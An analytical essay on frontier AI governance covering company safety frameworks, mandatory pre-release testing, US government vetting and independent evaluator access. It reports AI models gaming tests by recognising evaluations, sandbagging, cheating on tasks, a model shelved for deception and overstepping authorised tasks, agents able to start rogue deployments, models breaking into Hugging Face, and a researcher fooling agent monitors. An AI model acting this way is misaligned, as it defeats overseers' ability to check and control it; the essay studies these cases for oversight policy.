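Researchers have found it easier to assess AI companies' published safety frameworks than their conduct. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or named a capability at which they would pause development.

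That is a demanding standard for documents that were mostly less than two years old, and a low score does not prove that a company is careless. But low scores suggest that companies could improve their frameworks considerably just by copying one another.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used public evidence to grade 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023, which went well beyond frameworks. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. But a company with excellent security that it never describes would also score zero, so the study measures disclosure at least as much as behaviour.

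In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An outsider could make this accusation only because the framework was public, but the ambiguous wording also allowed OpenAI to dispute it.

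### Can a company be held to rules it wrote itself?

Many campaigners think the whole approach is wrong. Five days before the Call, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told US Senate leaders in a letter that the government should set binding safety standards and that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They added that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The objection is strong because companies are under pressure to compete.

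The usual reply is that publishing a safety framework makes it legally binding. In 2024, a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. SB 53 now penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, and the RAISE Act will do the same.

The reply is correct but limited, because neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards or forbids a company to weaken them. The company only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later, although its transparency report on the model would still be due at release.

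Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to break. OpenAI's governance framework says that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, which it could hardly violate. Because OpenAI has designated this document as its framework for California, it is less clear whether the state could penalise a breach of the *Preparedness Framework*, the only one of the two that explicitly requires safeguards for Critical models during development. A prosecutor could argue that the documents should be read as one, since OpenAI says that together they describe its practices, or that a broken promise in either amounts to a misleading statement.

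Some American lawmakers are trying to close these gaps. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), Illinois passed its own law in July 2026 that requires outside auditors to check every year whether large developers follow their frameworks. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which is a long wait in this industry. Auditors who only check whether a company follows its own rules will also pass a company whose rules are weak. The federal bill described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) would go further by having licensed outside bodies assess whether the framework itself is adequate.

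Even the lead sponsors of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois did not think those laws were sufficient. On 3 September they asked the companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development that third parties could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

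### What the Call adds

The request for a transparent protocol adds almost nothing to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have to do. California law requires them to publish a framework, and as signatories of the EU Code they have to show one to the AI Office. The Call is less precise than either set of rules, because it doesn't list the topics a protocol must cover, limit redaction or set a deadline for explaining a change.

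The Call does ask that the protocol contain more. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, and a company could comply by writing that it rarely uses them. Under the Call, the protocol must include independent evaluation and mandatory testing. The Call also has no threshold for revenue or computation, so it applies to companies that the American laws leave out, such as the Chinese developer in the earlier example.

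## Mandatory testing before release

The signatories want companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", according to the statement on the Finnish president's website. They do not say who would make the testing mandatory, which models would need it or what would happen to a company that skipped it.

### Three readings of "mandatory"

The plainest reading of the sentence is that each company makes the rule itself, by writing into its safety framework that it will not release an untested model. This would change little at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which already test their models. It would most help safety teams, which could cite the rule when a launch is near instead of having to win an argument for testing. California could also enforce the rule against large developers.

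"Mandatory" can also mean that a law requires the tests. Such a law would apply even to companies that would rather not test, but a legislature would first have to decide which models and dangers it covers. A company could still release its product without testing it, and the state would take action against the company afterwards.

Testing could instead be a condition of market access, as it is for medicines, so that a company couldn't sell a model without evidence from tests. Delay would then cost the company money, giving it a strong reason to get the tests done. This reading would suit signatories with no frontier developers and few testers of their own, since Kenya or Moldova could ask for proof that somebody competent had tested the model elsewhere. But a company might decide that a small market isn't worth the effort, which would widen the gap in access that the signatories say they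 want to avoid.

The call's grammar suggests a rule for companies to adopt, but the Norwegian minister's remarks on launch day point towards a law. The European Commission already has powers that come close to controlling market access.

### One model under six sets of rules

A testing rule has to specify what triggers a test, what the tests look for, who runs them, what counts as failing and who can stop the release. A trigger based on dangerous abilities is closer to what people worry about than a computation threshold is, but finding out whether a model has those abilities already requires testing it.

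The American company from the earlier example has annual revenue of $20 billion and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants its staff to use the model from 1 March 2027 and plans to sell it from 1 May. This time it also wants to offer a chatbot in mainland China, and the model meets South Korea's extra conditions.

| Rules | Trigger | What the tests look for | Who runs them | What counts as failing | Who can stop the sale |
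|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations | Under the Code: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The company, often with outsiders; the AI Office can run its own | Risk that the company judges unacceptable; the AI Office can disagree | The Commission |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, as the company's framework sets out | The company | Whatever the framework says | Nobody |
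| New York | The same | The same | The company | The same | Nobody on safety grounds |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, plus the decree's conditions | Risks over the model's whole life | The company, which reports to the ministry | No pass mark | The ministry, for a breach of the Act |
| China | A public service that could sway opinion | Mostly forbidden content | The company or a firm it hires, before official review | Too many unacceptable answers | The Cyberspace Administration |
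| US federal scheme | A classified score for hacking ability | Hacking ability | Government agencies | Unpublished | Formally nobody |

The company would need official clearance before 1 May only in China. It would have to file a registration statement and pay a fee in New York, and send the AI Office a report on the model, but it would not need approval from either before the sale.

Suppose that tests in April show the model can break into well-defended systems without human help. If the company has signed the EU Code, it has promised to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It could add safeguards, decide that they are good enough and launch on time, unless the Commission disagreed strongly enough to use its emergency power. In California and New York, the company would have to check what its own framework says about such a model. In South Korea, it would have to reduce the risk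 and report what it had done. The US government would very likely ask for a delay, given the events of June 2026. The Chinese authorities might well clear the chatbot, because questions about politics would not reveal its ability to break into systems.

### A duty to test and a duty to pass

Mandatory testing provides information, but making release depend on the results also requires a pass mark and somebody with the authority to refuse release. China has the most precise pass mark of the six. Under its 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. China can set this mark because its authorities have a settled idea of which answers are forbidden, whereas nobody has an equally settled idea of how much loss of control is too much.

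The EU Code requires models to pass an assessment, but the company judges whether its own model passes, subject to correction by the AI Office. New York nearly had a stricter requirement. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the text that replaced it in March 2026 has no such ban.

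American companies have proposed both kinds of duty to Congress. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published a plan for mandatory independent testing that would let the government block or delay a release that posed catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The risks would include AI that speeds up AI development, biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control.

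OpenAI's plan centres on a compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. OpenAI argues that the government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and secure computing facilities. But CAISI could not block a release, and the company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that marked up the plan, points out that the requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

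The deadline in OpenAI's plan matters as much as the missing veto. A drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it, but under this plan a company could release a model if the regulator didn't respond in time. An agency with too few testers would therefore let models through without adequate testing. If the same agency had a veto and no deadline, it would delay their release.

A company can also withhold a model that fails its own tests. On 28 September 2026, a week after the Call, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had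 trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

This is the best evidence that a self-imposed rule can work, since OpenAI gave up a flagship launch while competing with other companies. But it is a single case, and following such a rule is easier for a company whose next model is nearly ready. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. No outside body had to confirm that it met the standard its predecessor had missed, and OpenAI could have changed the standard.

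### Whether deployment includes internal use

The Call partly bases its case on AI systems that got around the safeguards used in testing. A model under test usually has no customers yet, so if "deployment" means release to the public, a company could comply fully with the Call and still have the kind of accident that prompted it.

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but it also requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews test results before using a model extensively in-house. The AI Act has no such clause, so there is a dispute over when its duties begin. Under the American order, the 30 days run back from release to outside partners, so a company could use a model internally for months before the government saw it.

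Testing a model before internal use is harder than testing it before launch, because the model may still be changing in training and engineers often want to use it as soon as it looks useful. A company could test at fixed points during training and again before it gives the model new permissions, such as access to the company's code. But testing can itself be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began in a test environment, so a rule that requires earlier testing also has to cover containment.

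Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) calls for oversight throughout development and use, instead of a single laboratory intervention aimed at "frontier" models. The institute is right that a test before release cannot show what millions of users will do with a model afterwards. That is a reason to add later checks, but testing before release is still needed because a model cannot be recalled once its weights are online.

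### How Washington came to approve releases

The American scheme began with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos, its new frontier model, was exceptionally good at hacking. In May the White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with such models before other partners received them. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). President Trump signed a 30-day version on 2 June.

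Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order sets no date for public release, so the wait before ordinary customers get the model could be longer than 30 days or much shorter. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

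The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) notes that developers may decline to take part in this arrangement, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. And because the threshold covers only hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

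By then the government had already shown that it could act without the procedure. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export-control law against both models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) that adversaries might exploit.

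Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, and the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to withdraw both models worldwide. This was probably because an online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign. The models were unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July.

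The next case was OpenAI, which had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved the public launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the models the next day, 13 days later than planned.

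#### Whether this is licensing

In August, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the administration's steps let the president determine the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

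Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, when the government had finished its framework and kept it secret for two months. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the Call because, if the framework does stop them, Washington could prevent the AI Office or the British institute from testing an American model before release.

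People who agree with Conner on little else have reached the same conclusion. On the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune (2026) that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

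The legal objection is that a president cannot create a licence by order. The law journal Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit scheme without a statute behind it. That is probably true of a formal scheme. But the courts would protect only a company willing to sue, and a developer may prefer losing two weeks of sales to fighting the department that controls its exports.

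"Licensing" therefore describes the effect better than the form, because an applicant for a real licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of licensing, "arbitrary" and after the fact, and raised the suspicion that a feud over military uses of Claude was behind it. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the security concern was genuine. Outsiders cannot settle whether the action was justified while the evidence is secret.

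Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the federal bill on outside assessors, wants the job in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Microsoft's case for compulsory government tests

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft asked Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 to replace this improvisation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that companies test their own models, that qualified outsiders check them, and that the government test the most advanced ones before release. The government would be involved because those models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and officials have expertise and sensitive data that help in probing them.

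A model that failed testing would not always be banned. The government could begin by asking for more information, tests or safeguards, then attach conditions to the model's use, and in serious cases restrict the developer's computing power or put the work under stronger public control. In a speech, Smith compared his proposed agency to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). He had already called for licensing in 2023.

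Microsoft would also bar private companies from two kinds of AI, regardless of test results. One is AI built to break encryption, and the other is AI that keeps improving itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*.

Other companies have taken similar positions. By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but differed on how much power the US government should have.

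Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accused Microsoft of seeking rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The plan partly addresses this, because compulsory testing would apply only at the "true frontier" and would exclude open-weight models. But the open-weight exemption is the weakest part of the proposal. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by months, so an ability that officials judged too dangerous to release in spring could be free to download by winter.

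#### Delay, cost and state control

Opponents of government vetting say it slows everything down. AEI, a free-market think tank, prefers standards that develop from practice and warns that a licensing regime can end up protecting incumbents from competition. RANE warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. The two delays of 2026 lasted only 19 and 13 days, and it is very unlikely that either changed the course of the industry. They also affected only two companies, and delays would matter more if ten models were waiting to be vetted.

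Its length would depend on funding. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton supports compulsory vetting on the grounds that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for systematic assessment of models. The hypothetical company above earns that much in under seven hours. Charging developers for the tests, as regulators do in other industries, would be an obvious remedy, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

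The objection about state control is harder to answer. A government that can stop a company from selling a model can ask for favours in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that officials would begin with reasonable safety conditions and then restrict what a model may say, as in China. Conner, from the other side of politics, imagines an administration that gives one party's campaign early access to a new model and denies it to the other's.

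Either could come true without compulsory testing. In June, the administration blocked a release under an export law, with no published test and no duty to give reasons. A statute that allowed refusal only for a few named dangers would narrow that power, but it would also make the power permanent and provide staff to exercise it. The appeal to a court in Conner's proposal therefore matters more than the tests.

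### How far the results can be trusted

All these schemes rely on tests to show what a model will do later. Testers can miss an ability because they run out of time or ask in the wrong way. A newer problem is that models can detect when they are being tested.

Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. People scored 0.92. Far more capable models have been released since.

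Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from its user. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the model also acted covertly less often when it identified a situation as a test, so some of the improvement may have occurred because it recognised the tests.

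Anthropic reported something similar in the 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw so much awareness of testing in an early version that it did not think its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

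A model could also hide an ability by failing tests on purpose, and a regulator might not notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team trained some of five models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. Because the exercise used so few models and trained them to underperform, it provides little evidence of how often models do this without such training.

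A bad result therefore deserves more trust than a good one. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in OpenAI's tests, and that was reason enough to stop it, whether or not it had detected that it was being tested. A model that behaves perfectly may be safe, or it may have detected the test. A requirement to pass relies on good results, so a careful regulator would also ask for safeguards that work even if the test was wrong. Microsoft's paper proposes one for high-risk systems, an externally controlled brake that can pause or shut down the AI, though the brake would also need testing.

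## Independent evaluation and access for evaluators

A company that tests its own model also has a product to sell, so outsiders have reason to discount its good results. The Call therefore asks for independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something similar. On 12 September 2026, nine days before the Call, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). People in the industry call this embedded evaluation because the evaluators work inside the company. The two companies' later actions are the best guide to how the Call's demand might work in practice.

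### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

Evaluators give a model tasks to find out what it can do or tends to do, while auditors check whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. For example, testing a model cannot confirm a company's claim that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An auditor would need to see a list of the agents and the monitoring logs, and to talk to the engineers who run the system.

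Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that audits should cover the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and safety decisions. In December 2025, most outside assessors looked only at models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) combines auditing companies with assessing models by having the evaluator start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them.

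The Call mentions only evaluation, while the press release from the President of the Republic of Finland also includes auditing. The broader wording makes more sense because evaluators are supposed to assess "risks", and many risks depend on how a company guards and uses its models. But a company that preferred the narrower reading could cite the Call's wording.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes findings that evaluators could not have reached by questioning Claude. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

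### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators of frontier models have even fewer potential clients than accountants do.

Three days before the Call, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions would bar AI companies from owning or governing an evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or making its payment depend on its findings, but would allow an ordinary fee. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from the access they demand, though that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

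Evaluators differ in their financial ties to AI companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit laboratory takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR relies on donors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as Anthropic's evaluators. It is hard to see how Accenture meets the Forum's conditions, because it sells services built on Claude and announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025.

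A levy on AI developers could fund independent evaluators, provided someone other than the developers distributed the money. When many companies pay into one fund, no single company can punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. There is a precedent in German boiler inspection. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after an explosion at a German brewery killed one person in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, part of the network that now inspects German cars.

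The companies have so far chosen their own embedded evaluators. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who works on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. People who will see trade secrets need some vetting, but a company could use it to keep out its sharpest critics. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing.

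Publication rights differ even more. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. The second restriction is more serious because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

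Even an evaluator with the right to publish may hold back criticism. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, METR discloses that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not need for its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a government inspector would have less reason to hold back.

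### Who decides that an evaluator is qualified

In practice, the company decides whether an evaluator is qualified. Signatories of the EU Code must use evaluators who know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. These criteria are sensible, but nobody certifies that an evaluator meets them. Anthropic asks for expertise in testing frontier models, including an understanding of how a test can mislead.

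Governments have begun to write guidance on good practice. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. But a minister in Kenya or Moldova would not learn from such guidance whether a particular firm is competent.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors with several tiers and a separate endorsement for each speciality, because an expert in pathogens may know nothing about network security. They also want a body that would supervise these auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States.

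Accreditation could come too early, because methods for testing frontier models change every few months. A certificate based on last year's methods might favour large consultancies that are good at paperwork over small groups that are good at finding problems. The alternative for now is to rely on reputation, which works tolerably in a field where most experts know one another but doesn't help outsiders much.

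### What sufficient access would include

Experts have not agreed on how much access is sufficient. After a meeting in May 2026 that brought together about 40 people from laboratories, evaluators and policy institutions, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported that there was still no shared working definition. The main options, from least to most, are these:

| What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
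|---|---|---|
| The released product | Weaknesses that any customer could exploit | Abilities that safeguards hide; any danger before release |
| The model before release, ideally with safeguards off | Dangerous abilities; ways around the safeguards | Rare behaviour; hidden triggers for misbehaviour |
| Some internals, and permission to train the model further | Rare answers; abilities that questions alone do not bring out | Behaviour that only a deeper look would expose |
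| Full internals | Signs that a model recognises a test or is concealing something | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Documents on training and internal tests | Gaps in the company's tests; selective reporting | Whatever the documents omit |
| Staff and internal systems | Whether the company does what it has written down | Deliberate deception by the company |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) develops an earlier classification of model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model questions and read its answers, sometimes including its chain of thought. Black-box access is much more useful when the model's safeguards are removed. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks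 the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The evaluator can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse.

Grey-box access includes the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. At a million questions a day, it would give that answer about 100 times a day, but an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can instead calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

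Evaluators with grey-box access can also train the model on their own examples, which helps when a model hides an ability. In the British exercise in which one team trained models to underperform, prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but further training did, even with a single correct example. But the same training sometimes improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

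White-box access lets evaluators examine everything inside a model, including the calculations behind each answer. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need it because a model may recognise a test without mentioning this in its chain of thought. With this access, an evaluator could repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested.

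Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. This seems a reasonable reading of "sufficient", because a fixed level would be excessive for a small update and inadequate for something like Astra. They also point out that one kind of access cannot replace another. For example, an evaluator who has read all the training data but can only question the model may still miss a hidden trigger.

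In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But the company may keep changing the model during that time, so evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases.

### What the existing rules require

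The EU Code comes closest to the Call's demand. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

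The second exception makes sense for a company that cannot find an evaluator, but it also means the shortage of evaluators weakens the rule. A company could issue a call for evaluators with terms so unattractive that nobody competent would apply, and the AI Office would have to detect this.

After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

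The AI Office can evaluate models itself when a company's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. Of the arrangements compared here, only this one lets an outside body insist on access and fine a company for refusing.

California and New York require large developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors, and neither state sets a minimum level of access. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

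The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in the United States work through voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI, but doubts that CAISI is free of industry influence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. UK AISI argues that independent testers have more legitimacy partly because they can choose which risks to examine. This is true of testers with secure access, but Sexton points out that companies can leave the American arrangement whenever they like.

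### What outsiders tested in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can count reliably how many major releases had outside testing. Companies sometimes mention evaluators in their system cards without naming them, and often leave out the methods. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and that companies often updated a system without inviting the evaluators back. The better-documented cases include these:

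| What outsiders examined | Who | Time and access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs | Early versions and launch candidates | METR saw it cheat on some tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | About a week or less | Little deception, perhaps because the model recognised the tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | An early version | Too much awareness of testing to judge the model's alignment |
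| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | METR | Four-week assessment period; chains of thought and non-public information | Agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations |

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the organisations that tested o3. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, also had about a week. That is a quarter of the time the EU Code treats as appropriate, although enforcement of the Code had not begun. A week was long enough to raise the suspicion that the model had recognised the tests, but Apollo would have needed more time or deeper access to determine whether it had.

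METR's report on four companies was more ambitious because it covered how they used AI internally, even when no release was imminent. METR asked whether AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to detect and shut down within months as the models improved.

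The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models, so METR could reach a conclusion about the companies as well as their products. But any company could have left the exercise without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its information. The finding about the four companies that stayed is therefore more reliable than any impression of the industry as a whole. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

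METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In July, Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. An evaluation of a finished model does not check whether the developer's test environments are secure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, although Apollo had an interest in making it because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

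#### The embedded pilots

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

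Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and documents for safety cases. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge. This criticism is fair, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027. Even the pilot gives Transluce material that outside evaluators generally could not see before.

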